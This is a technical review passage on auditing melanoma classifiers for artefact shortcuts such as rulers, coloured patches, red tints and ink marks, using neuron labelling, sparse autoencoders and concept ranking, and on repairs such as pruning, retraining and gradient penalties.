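The three artefacts were already on the suspect list, so the melanoma audit mainly confirmed what people expected. SemanticLens can also find unlisted cues, as Dreyer and colleagues showed with a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet. Among the neurons that contributed to the class "ox" but matched no phrase on the list, they found some for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear in the ox photographs. A person had to inspect those neurons to work out what they represented. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* project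 page describes the human input as minimal, which is fair for the labelling, but people also have to write the lists and interpret the neurons the lists do not cover.

The ox experiment tested whether the labels predict a network's behaviour. According to the neuron labels, the ResNet50 relied on palm trees and a VGG16 did not. Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of a man pulling a cart, with no ox, either on a savanna or under palm trees. Changing the savanna to palm trees affected the ResNet50's ox score much more than the VGG16's, as the labels had implied. No such generator was available for skin lesions, so the melanoma audit used edited photographs.

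### Pruning and retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs, pruning and retraining. To prune the network, they removed 40 artefact-labelled neurons from the 512 in the last convolutional layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. For retraining, they looked at the images that most activated those neurons and removed those with artefacts from the training data. They then retrained the network while pasting hand-made artefacts onto images at random, so that an artefact no longer indicated the diagnosis.

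Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test images without artefacts. The preprint gives one pair of figures for melanoma, a rise from 71.4% to 72.8%. Fewer than half of the 2,533 test images show melanoma, so this rise means fewer than 18 additional melanomas were correctly identified. Removing 40 neurons did no visible harm, which is reassuring, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

The more important test used poisoned images. The natural test images included no melanomas with a band-aid or red skin, so Dreyer and colleagues had to create them. For rulers and band-aids, they fitted a concept direction, traced it back to the pixels of a real image $A$ that contained the artefact, and blurred the result into a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. They then blended the artefact into a clean image $D$:

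$$D_{\text{poisoned}} = D \circ (1-M) + A \circ M$$

Here $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The new image shows the artefact where $M$ is 1 and the original where $M$ is 0.

Pruning reduced the network's sensitivity to these artefacts only slightly, while retraining reduced it greatly. After pruning, an added red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%.

The direction of that last error is puzzling. If the network treats red skin as evidence for "other", a red tint should make it miss melanomas, and its accuracy on non-melanoma images should stay the same or rise. The reported drop in accuracy on those images means that the tint made the network classify more harmless lesions as melanoma.

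The way the tint was made may explain part of this. Dreyer and colleagues blended every pixel with a pinkish red, the average colour of real test images with red skin:

$$r' = 0.7r + 0.3 \times 231, \qquad g' = 0.7g + 0.3 \times 128, \qquad b' = 0.7b + 0.3 \times 151$$

This changes the lesion as well as the skin around it. A dark brown pixel with the values (90, 60, 50) becomes a much lighter, redder (132, 80, 80). The difference between any two pixels also shrinks to 70% of its original size, so the whole image loses contrast. Neurons for red colours within a lesion, which are on the valid list for melanoma, might respond to the change. DeGrave and colleagues also found that a pink tint pushed different classifiers in opposite directions. The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to a red cast over the whole image, but it is a poor test of how the network responds to reddened skin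 around an unchanged lesion. Tinting only the surrounding skin would test that better.

### Neurons with several meanings

SemanticLens gives each neuron one average embedding and one label. This works well if the neuron responds to one kind of thing. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and their average embedding can be misleading.

Suppose that 14 of a neuron's 20 example images show rulers and 6 show hairs, and for simplicity that the embeddings of rulers and hairs are perpendicular. The average embedding is $(0.7, 0.3)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to "ruler" and 0.39 to "hairs". The neuron is therefore labelled "ruler", and the hairs are left out of the audit. With ten images of each, the similarity to both is 0.71. A phrase whose embedding lies between the two, perhaps "irregular dark streaks", might then score higher than either,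 and an auditor would mistake a neuron that responds to two artefacts for one that detects a valid sign of melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues propose a measure that can warn of this. A program sorts the neuron's example images into two clusters and adds up the embeddings in each, which gives the vectors $A_k$ and $B_k$. The polysemanticity score is then

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - s(A_k, B_k)$$

The score is 1 for the neuron with rulers and hairs, and close to 0 if both clusters show the same thing. A related measure, clarity, is the average similarity between all pairs of example images. These measures, and a third for the similarity between neurons, correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74 in studies with more than 218 paid online participants. The participants looked at everyday photographs, so it is uncertain whether the scores would agree as well with dermatologists' judgements of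 skin lesions.

VGG networks are a hard case. In their ImageNet experiments, Dreyer and colleagues found several polysemantic neurons in VGG16, which often matched neither the valid nor the suspect phrases. For this reason they trained the melanoma detector with an extra penalty on the activations $Z_i$ of the last convolutional layer:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{k^+} \sum_i |Z_i|$$

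$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification error, $k^+$ is the number of neurons with non-zero activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours representing each image with few active neurons. In a VGG13 network with batch normalisation, trained on a small part of ImageNet, a strong penalty ($\lambda = 80$) lowered average polysemanticity from 85% to 72% and raised clarity from 36% to 48%. The melanoma detector was trained with a much weaker penalty ($\lambda = 1$), so it probably kept more of its mixed neurons.

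A neuron can respond to several things, and studying smaller parts of the network does not necessarily solve this. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits each neuron's contribution by the attention head that processes it, and some of the resulting neuron-head pairs still respond to several things.

### What the strongest activations leave out

SemanticLens labels each neuron in the melanoma detector using only the 20 images that activate it most, or 0.8% of the test set. On average, a neuron's activation for the twentieth image was still more than 40% of its maximum, which suggests that these images do show what the neuron responds to most. But the label doesn't reflect weaker responses to other images, so a neuron that responds strongly to a few rulers and moderately to hundreds of pigment networks would be labelled a ruler neuron, even though most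 of its effect on the diagnoses might come from the pigment.

Other labelling methods use more information. CLIP-Dissect, which *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses to study vision transformers, compares a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for many concepts across a set of images. It also gives the example images unequal weights, so one odd example affects the label less. A third method, INVERT, compares activations with labels that people gave the images.

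Dreyer and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet networks. They generated 40 pictures of each concept and measured the neuron's average activation $a_i(t)$ for each concept $t$. A label $c$ then scores

$$\phi(i,c) = \frac{a_i(c) - \min_t a_i(t)}{\max_t a_i(t) - \min_t a_i(t)}$$

so a label gets 1 if no other concept activates the neuron more, and 0 if none activates it less. The table shows the averages for 200 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

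| Set of possible labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paco: 531 labels for objects, parts and attributes | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Broden: 1,344 labels, including textures and colours | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet: 1,000 object classes | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

SemanticLens did best with Paco, where cropping probably helps because object parts are small. It did worst of the three with the other two sets. In the ResNet networks, it was the best or closer to the best. The melanoma detector is a VGG16, and its list includes many textures and colours, so it resembles the case in which SemanticLens did badly. But the list is much shorter than Broden's, and a person can check a label such as "band-aid" at a glance. The labels for the three named artefact neurons are easier to trust than those for subtle features like an irregular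 pseudonetwork.

One possible improvement is to also show the labelling model contrastive examples, which are images that look similar to those that activate the neuron but hardly activate it themselves. If a neuron responds to rulers beside dark lesions but not to dark lesions alone, the comparison rules out "dark lesion" as a label. FALCON, an earlier labelling method, uses such images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests them on neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Its medical case uses ISIC 2019 and the same skin-specific CLIP model.

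### What the labelling model has learned

The labels also depend on CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that a labelling model can distort the audit if it has too little training in a field or relies on shortcuts of its own. There is some reason for concern about both problems with WhyLesionCLIP.

The image-text model's skin-specific training used captions from GPT-4V reports, from which its makers kept only the medically relevant findings. The captions may therefore have included few phrases about artefacts such as scale bars, which are not medical findings. The model can evidently still tell rulers and band-aids apart, but it might do less well with gel, lens reflections or faint traces of ink.

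WhyLesionCLIP also learned from the ISIC archive, which supplied the audited detector's images. If GPT-4V described lesions beside a ruler as more irregular, for example, WhyLesionCLIP could have learned to place rulers close to "irregular border". A neuron that responds to rulers might then be labelled "irregular border", a valid sign of melanoma. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the auditor could check by erasing the ruler from the neuron's example images and labelling them again. If the ruler caused the wrong label, the label should change.

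### Why pruning failed although the audit found the artefacts

A correct label identifies one neuron that responds to an artefact, but pruning works only if the labelled neurons account for most of the artefact's effect. Suppose that a round blue patch with a smooth edge raises the activations of three neurons and, for simplicity, that each contributes directly to the score for "other".

| Neuron's label | Rise in activation | Weight towards "other" | Effect on the score |
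|---|---|---|---|
| Blue band-aid | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Uniform color | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Regular border | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The audit correctly identifies the band-aid neuron as having the largest effect. But removing it takes away only 1.2 of the patch's total effect of 3.0, so 60% remains. The other two neurons respond most strongly to genuine signs of a benign mole, so their labels are correct and they stay in the network. Pruning them too would remove more of the patch's effect, but also evidence that the classifier needs. Pruning also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they still pass information about the patch to the remaining neurons.

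The ImageNet results make this explanation plausible for a VGG16. In the ox audit, a single neuron accounted for up to 60.8% of the relevance in the ResNet50 but at most 8.0% in the VGG16, where relevance was evidently spread over many neurons. Pruning might therefore work better in a ResNet, although Dreyer and colleagues did not test that on skin lesions.

Several neurons can also have nearly the same meaning. Dreyer and colleagues measure this redundancy by finding the most similar other neuron for each of the $m$ neurons in a layer and averaging the similarities:

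$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq k} s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

Pruning can still work when neurons are redundant, provided every copy gets the right label so that an auditor can remove them all. It fails when some copies fall just below the threshold or get a neighbouring label. The activation penalty was meant to reduce redundancy, and it did so in a VGG13 without batch normalisation, from 82% to 53%. In the version with batch normalisation, which is closer to the melanoma detector, redundancy rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. A high redundancy score is only a hint that neurons are duplicates, because two neurons can respond to similar-looking things and still affect the diagnosis differently.

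Some of the remaining sensitivity may arise because the pasted objects are unfamiliar, not because of the shortcut, as in Nauta and colleagues' retrained network. Retraining made such objects familiar by showing the network pasted artefacts throughout its training, which pruning cannot do. The test also used pasted artefacts, so the comparison somewhat favours retraining. A fairer test would add a kind of artefact that was missing from the retraining, or use new photographs of melanomas taken beside real rulers and patches.

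An auditor who still wants to prune could choose the neurons by experiment instead of by label, inserting a patch into clean images and recording which activations change. In the example, this would also find the "uniform color" and "regular border" neurons. The auditor could then see how much evidence about the lesion pruning would remove along with the response to the patch, and decide whether pruning is worth trying.

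## Audits of image-text models applied to skin lesions

Most of the networks audited so far were trained directly on ISIC images. Many newer systems start from a much larger model already trained on images and captions, and researchers add only a small classifier or a written question. Janizek and colleagues trace this change in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. In the 2010s, convolutional networks learned from hand-assigned labels. By the early 2020s, captions could replace those labels, and transformers learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The most recent systems are large multimodal models, which accept a mixture of text and images and answer in text.

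In 2026, Attia and Mukherjee still describe the usual dermoscopy classifier as the older type, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on skin lesions. An auditor may therefore encounter either this type or an image-text model, and a shortcut can arise in different places.

| System | How it reaches a diagnosis | Where a shortcut can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image encoder with a linear classifier | The classifier weights the numbers that the encoder outputs | In those weights, which come from labelled lesions |
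| Image-text model with a text prompt | It compares the image with phrases such as "melanoma" | In the captions it learned from |
| Large multimodal model | It completes a sentence with "benign" or "malignant" | In its training data, or in example images in the prompt |

Part of the audit is easier when the encoder is frozen and a linear classifier computes the melanoma score as $w \cdot x + c$ from the encoder's output $x$. Moving $x$ along a direction $v$ then changes the score by $w \cdot v$ per unit. This gradient is the same for every image, which avoids the variation that complicated TCAV.

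Choosing the directions to test is harder. The encoder represents far more than skin lesions, and its makers may not have published their training data. Its individual neurons are also hard to interpret, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features that are easier to recognise.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the common version:

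$$z = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

1. The encoder multiplies the activations $x$ by a table of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$, and produces one number for each feature in the dictionary.
2. The sparsity constraint, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then removes any negative numbers that remain.
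3. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its number and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations.

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ on the size of the entries of $z$, which also drives most of them to zero. Neither version needs image labels.

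A layer with two neurons can represent three features. For example, the dictionary vectors could be $(1,0)$ for a ruler, $(0,1)$ for dark pigment and $(0.6,0.8)$ for redness, with all the constants set to zero. If an image produces the activations $(3,4)$, an auditor who looked at each neuron separately might report a ruler and dark pigment. An encoder that uses the same three vectors as its weights gives the features values of 3, 4 and 5, respectively. With $K=1$, only the 5 for redness remains, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6,0.8) = (3,4)$, reproducing the original activations from one feature that no single neuron represents.

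Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied a top-k autoencoder to WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-specific model that had supplied the neuron labels in the SemanticLens audit. Their decomposition is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{30{,}000} a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the class token after the last transformer block. The class token is an extra vector that the transformer processes along with the image tiles and then uses to represent the whole image. Each component has a vector $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, and at most 64 of the 30,000 activations differ from zero for any one image. The constant $b$ is the same for every image, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the reconstruction misses. The autoencoder learned from the ISIC sets of 2019, 2020 and 2024. A cue that these features reconstruct badly would remain in $\varepsilon$, where nobody would find it by browsing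 the dictionary.

To estimate how much component $j$ contributes to a score $y$, Dreyer and colleagues multiply its activation by the gradient:

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

$R_j$ approximates how far the score would fall if the component's activation were zero. In tests on everyday photographs, removing components in the order given by $R_j$ lowered the model's score much faster than removing them at random. The ranking was much worse when $R_j$ was averaged over random photographs instead of photographs of the class in question, so a melanoma audit would need to average it over images with the relevant diagnosis.

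### The red-hue component in WhyLesionCLIP

The audited system was a linear classifier (logistic regression) trained on WhyLesionCLIP's image embeddings of 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from ISIC 2019. Two of the components that contributed most to non-melanoma predictions represented a red or pink hue. They accounted for, on average, 4.9% and 2.8% of the total relevance. Component 2703 was especially sensitive to red tones.

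Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether redness in the photograph changes the diagnosis. They doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum of 1.

| | Original images | Red doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas classified correctly | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions classified correctly | 68.1% | 82.8% |

After the edit, the classifier misses about 21 more melanomas in every hundred, while its accuracy on other lesions rises by almost 15 points. Both changes show a shift towards predicting non-melanoma. If the edit had only destroyed useful detail, accuracy on other lesions would probably not have risen so much. Balanced accuracy falls only from 74.3% to about 71.4%, because the gain on other lesions offsets most of the loss on melanomas.

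The experiment shows less clearly where the redness has to be. Dreyer and colleagues describe it as a background artefact, but their edit, like the pink tint in the SemanticLens audit, also changes the lesion. It can alter a dark lesion more than the skin around it. For example, the edit changes only the red value of these two RGB pixels, raising it by 0.20 to 1.00 in a light skin pixel (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) and by 0.35 to 0.70 in a brown lesion pixel (0.35, 0.24, 0.20). The lesion turns from dark brown to bright red and loses a recognised sign of melanoma, so some of the new errors may be a reasonable response to the changed lesion.

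Training the classifier again with random noise made it less sensitive to red. Dreyer and colleagues took non-melanoma images in which component 2703 had an activation above 2.5, about two standard deviations above its mean, and others in which it was below 1.0. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction $u_{\text{red}}$. During training, they shifted each image's activations $x$ by a random amount along it:

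$$x' = x + 0.5\,(p - 0.5)\,u_{\text{red}}, \qquad p \text{ drawn evenly between 0 and 1}$$

Because the shift is unrelated to the diagnosis, the classifier gains less by relying on that direction. Doubling the red now lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before.

The noise runs along this average difference, $u_{\text{red}}$, rather than along the component's own vector $v_{2703}$. This direction is similar to a pattern-based direction and has the same weakness. Leaving melanomas out of both groups keeps the difference between melanoma and other diagnoses out of $u_{\text{red}}$, but the redder group may contain more vascular lesions, which are red, so $u_{\text{red}}$ may also reflect that difference in diagnosis.

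After retraining, component 2703 counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the component represents redness in the lesion, since some melanomas have little pigment and look pink or red. But they had called the same component a background artefact before retraining, and it may well respond to both the artefact and redness in the lesion.

Classifying with a text prompt might avoid the shortcut, since no classifier would be trained on the ISIC labels. On everyday photographs, prompts were less vulnerable to such correlations than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings. They had other weaknesses, including ambiguous words such as "crane" and writing in the image. More detailed prompts helped with ambiguous words but made no measurable difference to spurious correlations. The experiment with red skin images tested only the linear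 classifier, so we don't know whether prompts would do better for melanoma.

### Would another training run find the same features?

The number 2703 identifies a component in one particular dictionary. Because training starts from random values, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations can learn different features. To measure how different, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained each kind of autoencoder three times, paired the features from separate runs one to one, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair.

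On a general CLIP model, only about 4,000 of the 12,288 features in a standard autoencoder's dictionary, or about a third, recurred in the other runs with a similarity above 0.7. An auditor who reads one whole dictionary may therefore spend much of the time on features that another run would not produce.

Their tests on artificial data suggest that large dictionaries are especially hard to recover. They generated activations of 768 numbers, each from about 60 known features, and checked whether a top-k autoencoder recovered those features. The average similarity between the recovered and true features was 0.98 with 3,072 true features, 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.23 with 9,216. The WhyLesionCLIP dictionary is also top-k and has 30,000 components. These results are a reason to train a second dictionary, though they don't show that the first is wrong, because real activations are structured differently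 from the artificial ones.

Choi and colleagues trace the instability partly to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature values in a single pass. Errors in those estimates then distort the dictionary as it learns. Their alternative, ConSDL, solves a separate problem for each image:

$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wa - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction from the dictionary $W$, and the second keeps most values at zero. The second term also makes the remaining values too small, so ConSDL estimates them again without it. A further penalty makes near-duplicate features less likely to be active for the same image. About 9,000 of ConSDL's features, roughly three quarters of the dictionary, recurred on the CLIP model. ConSDL needs more computing time, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on a dermatology model.

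ConSDL also tended to split broad features into narrower ones. A standard autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five, including ones for bottle necks and bubbles. A similar split could help with component 2703 if one feature represented red skin and another represented a red lesion.

A feature can recur across dictionaries without being used by the classifier, and an unstable feature can still lead to a real shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues measured the effect of red on melanoma accuracy by editing photographs, so that result does not depend on the dictionary. The dictionary's instability matters more for negative results, because the encoder may still respond to rulers when one dictionary has no ruler feature.

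Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has named than for detecting named ones. In tests on language models, classifiers that used the autoencoder's features were no better at detecting a named concept than classifiers that used the original activations, as expected, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it comes from. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some support for the argument in images, reporting that autoencoder features from the general vision model DINOv3 matched known visual concepts better than features from simpler decompositions on almost all measures. An auditor with labelled ruler images should therefore start with a concept direction, then use an autoencoder to look for cues that the labels don't cover.

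### MONET, PanDerm and other dermatology encoders

Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on encoders for medical scans, as in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026). Each dictionary describes only the encoder it was trained on, so researchers cannot simply reuse the WhyLesionCLIP components for other widely used skin models, such as PanDerm and MONET. MONET is an image-text model built from medical literature.

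The image encoders MONET and PanDerm represent more than the lesion. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) compares how well image representations predict facts about the patient. On one large collection, MONET scored 0.50 and PanDerm 0.49 at predicting body region, against 0.09 for a random baseline. On a smaller set, they scored only 0.19 and 0.15, against 0.08. Both also predicted the patient's age better than the baseline did. This information may be legitimate medical context or a trace of how someone assembled the archive. A melanoma classifier built on either encoder could use it, but these scores don't show whether one does.

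MONET can also be used for auditing, because it can label images with concepts, including artefacts. *Derm1M* (2025) introduces another model, DermLIP, and compares the two on artefacts in ISIC images. DermLIP does better in the paper's examples, although MONET has the larger image encoder. The choice of labelling model can therefore affect which artefacts an audit finds.

*DDxBasis* (2026) describes classifiers built on frozen encoders using a few axes, each of which separates some diagnoses from others. The first axis separates melanoma and nevus from benign and actinic keratoses, which resembles the first decision in a standard dermatological procedure. Another separates melanoma and nevus from vascular lesions and dermatofibroma (a benign skin nodule), apparently based on the pigment network. These axes describe differences between diagnoses, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features cover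 whatever the encoder represents. An auditor using the axes to find a ruler would have to look for it within one that already has a medical name.

### Ranking thousands of concepts in a multimodal model

Visual concept ranking (VCR) extends concept directions to models that answer in words. The auditor doesn't need to supply labelled examples, because an image-text model labels the images.

1. A CLIP-type model computes the similarity between every image and every word on a list. Janizek and colleagues used lists of up to 20,000 common English words, together with dermatological terms.
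2. The auditor runs each image through the multimodal model with the same question and records a layer's activations at the last position of the prompt.
3. For each concept $k$, a linear regression predicts the similarities $y_k$ from the table of activations $A$. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector $v_k$:

$$w_k = \arg\min_w \lVert Aw - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad v_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert}$$

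4. The score $S$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model completes the sentence with "malignant", adjusted for the word's length. The importance of a concept is the average effect of moving along its vector:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v_k$$

5. The auditor repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images, discards concepts whose effect does not differ reliably from zero, and ranks the rest. With 20,000 concepts, the threshold for significance is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

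Unlike a TCAV score, $\psi_k$ keeps the size of each change as well as its sign. But its direction still comes from regression weights, which can point in a different direction from the change a cue causes in the activations. The penalty $\lambda$ is needed because a layer has thousands of activations and the auditor may have only a few hundred images. A heavy penalty also moves the weights closer to a pattern-based direction, which should reduce this mismatch.

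Janizek and colleagues tested the method on OpenFlamingo, an open multimodal model, after fine-tuning it on images of simple shapes. They compared the importance the method assigned to each concept with the measured effect of the corresponding feature on the model's answers. The correlation was 0.53 across 800 combinations of model and feature, and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, such as square and circle. The method failed for the two pairs that concerned an object's position in the image, so it would probably also miss a classifier's reliance on where the lesion lies in the frame.

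Another test addressed correlated labels. In the training images, one feature appeared in 10% of the positive examples and 90% of the negative ones, so the model learned to treat it as negative evidence. In the audit images, the correlation was reversed, with the feature in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. VCR gave the right sign for the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated the CLIP labels with the model's answers. Using the model's gradients evidently protected the audit from misleading images, at least for the direction of the effect. The test did not measure the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes.

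### The "tattoo" concept and ink

The skin experiments used the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which contains ordinary clinical photographs and records each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Earlier work had found that commercial models did better on dark skin and worse on light skin when the prompt included example images with answers. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, and Janizek and colleagues could examine its activations.

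They ranked concepts separately for light skin (types I and II) and dark skin (V and VI), with and without examples in the prompt. "Tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin) raised the malignancy score in every setting except light skin with examples.

The concept names were misleading. When the researchers sorted the photographs by each concept, the top ones showed dermatologists' blue and purple ink marks, not tattoos or bleeding. The word list had no term for these marks, so each concept received the closest available name. Correcting the names required a person to look at the photographs.

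To test the ink directly, they generated images of plain light and dark skin with Google's Gemini 3. They added four purple dots to each image at random positions and measured the change in the malignancy score. They used the same purple for both skin types. The prompt with examples included 4 malignant and 12 benign photographs, balanced between light and dark skin.

| Skin | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
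|---|---|---|
| Light (types I and II) | Dots raise the malignancy score | Dots no longer matter |
| Dark (types V and VI) | Dots raise the malignancy score | Dots still raise it |

The results match all four predictions from the concept ranking. They also show that the wording and examples in a prompt can switch a shortcut on or off for some patients even when the model's weights stay the same, so an audit of one prompt may not apply to another.

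The experiment doesn't show how many real diagnoses would change, since the synthetic images had no lesions. The dark purple dots might also have looked like lesions. Adding brown dots of the same darkness would test this. Adding ink beside real lesions would be closer to clinical use. Dark purple stands out less on dark skin, so visibility alone is unlikely to explain why the effect persisted there.

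Ink may explain part of the change in accuracy. If ink accompanies malignant lesions in the test photographs, a model that stops using it on light skin loses a helpful cue, and its accuracy there falls. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example photographs may contain different amounts of ink for different skin types, but they did not vary the ink in the examples to test this.

In the larger OpenFlamingo-4B, another set of unexpected concepts, including "collar", "neck" and "teeth", lowered the malignancy score. These concepts corresponded to photographs of faces and necks, and "hair" corresponded to scalps. In tests with synthetic images, skin on a face or scalp received a lower malignancy score than plain skin. A model with this bias could miss cancers on the head. The bias would be hard to detect with saliency maps because the cue covers most of the picture.

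VCR requires gradients, so outsiders cannot apply it to commercial models that they can only query. The evidence on skin lesions comes from small open models released in 2023, so the ink result may not hold for today's far larger models.

### Finding patches in generated descriptions

*S²COPE*, by Xiang, Zhang and Mao, expresses visual cues in words from the start. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, and a separate CLIP model scores how well each description distinguishes its image from the others in a batch. In a batch full of birds, a description of one bird's wing markings would score higher than "small bird". Training then makes the vision-language model more likely to write the higher-scoring descriptions. The process uses no diagnoses or concept labels, and the training images were photographs of plants and animals.

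The generator was applied to ISIC images without further training and produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture", although nobody had given it the names of artefacts. The researchers then represented each image by its CLIP similarities to the generated concepts and trained a linear classifier on those similarities. This method audits readable descriptions more than activations. It can reveal that the archive contains patches, but it does not examine how an existing melanoma network represents them.

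Xiang and colleagues then used information about the patches to rank groups of concepts by how well they identified images from SONIC, the ISIC collection of benign lesions with coloured patches. They kept the ten best groups and used them to filter images. Of the images this filter flagged, 95.5% had patches (precision), and it caught 83.4% of all patch images (recall).

Retraining the classifier without the 6,463 flagged images reduced its reliance on patches. Inserting a patch into malignant test images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly made 74.9% of those diagnoses wrong before the retraining and 59.9% after it.

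The remaining error rate is high, perhaps partly because of the missed images. If the precision and recall apply to the training set, about 1,200 patch images remained in it. Nearly all of them would be benign, so a patch would still have predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly, though fewer images would have contained one. Unfamiliarity may also account for some of the errors, as it did in Nauta and colleagues' experiment.

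It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement. Removing thousands of benign images raises the share of malignant ones, which makes a classifier more likely to label any lesion malignant, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign images without patches instead would show how much of the 15-point drop comes from this. The comparison also doesn't show whether training the generator helped, because the classifiers before and after filtering used the same generator and concepts.

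## Removing a cue once it has been found

An engineer who knows that a melanoma classifier relies on a cue can change the training images, add a penalty to the training loss, or edit the activations of the finished network. Changing the images usually means retraining from scratch, while a penalty needs only some further training and an edit needs none. But penalties and edits depend on the outline or concept direction that the audit used to represent the cue, so they work less well if it is inaccurate.

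### Changing the training images

The simplest repair is to delete every image that shows the artefact, but this can discard a lot of data. In the collection that Nauta and colleagues used, deleting the images with coloured patches would remove nearly half of the benign lesions and probably almost all the children's moles. The filtering also has to be thorough. The S²COPE filter missed some patch images, and the retrained classifier still misdiagnosed many malignant lesions when a patch was inserted into the image.

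Editing the images keeps them in the training set and doesn't require inspecting the network. After Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the patches and retrained, pasting a patch into images lowered sensitivity by less than half as much as before. Maron and colleagues blanked out everything around the lesion. This removes many artefacts at once, but it depends on software that outlines the lesion well. It also leaves hair, reflections and colour casts on the lesion itself, and removes sun-damaged skin that may be legitimate evidence.

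The engineer can also add the artefact to images of every diagnosis, so that it no longer predicts any of them. In the SemanticLens audit, retraining this way worked much better than pruning neurons.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier's mistakes to decide which images to add. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the procedure and compares it with other repair methods.

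1. A generative model alters each training image just enough to flip the classifier's verdict, much as in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues.
2. A teacher, normally a medical expert, decides whether the altered picture really shows the other diagnosis.
3. If it does not, the picture joins the training set with its original label. If it does, the engineer discards it.
4. The engineer retrains the classifier and repeats the process until the teacher agrees with most of the flips.

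When the generator adds a patch to a photograph of a melanoma, the classifier may switch to "benign" even though the dermatologist still sees a melanoma. Adding the edited image to the training set provides an example of a melanoma with a patch, the combination missing from the ISIC images. The generator must be able to draw the cue, and DeGrave and colleagues warned that theirs had learned little about rare features.

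### Penalising the cue during training

A penalty adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If it is too low, the classifier keeps using the shortcut, and if it is too high, the classifier may also lose useful evidence.

"Right for the right reasons", or RRR, penalises sensitivity to pixels that belong to the artefact. It requires a mask $m$ for each image, with 1 on the artefact's pixels and 0 elsewhere:

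$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \sum_p \left( m_p \, \frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_p} \right)^2$$

The derivative measures how much the output would change if pixel $p$ changed slightly. If the derivative is 0.4 for a ruler pixel and 0.9 for a lesion pixel, only the ruler pixel adds to the penalty, and it adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

A derivative can miss a cue that matters. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the ruler and −4 from the rest of the image. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs zero, and a slight change to the ruler doesn't change that output. RRR therefore applies no penalty through this neuron. But in an image where the rest contributes −2, the same ruler would switch the neuron on.

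Rieger and colleagues addressed this with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which penalises the artefact's contribution instead of a derivative. It splits each activation into a part $\beta$ from the artefact's pixels and a part $\gamma$ from everything else. Where the network sets negative totals to zero, the two parts become

$$\beta' = \max(0,\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \max(0,\beta+\gamma) - \max(0,\beta)$$

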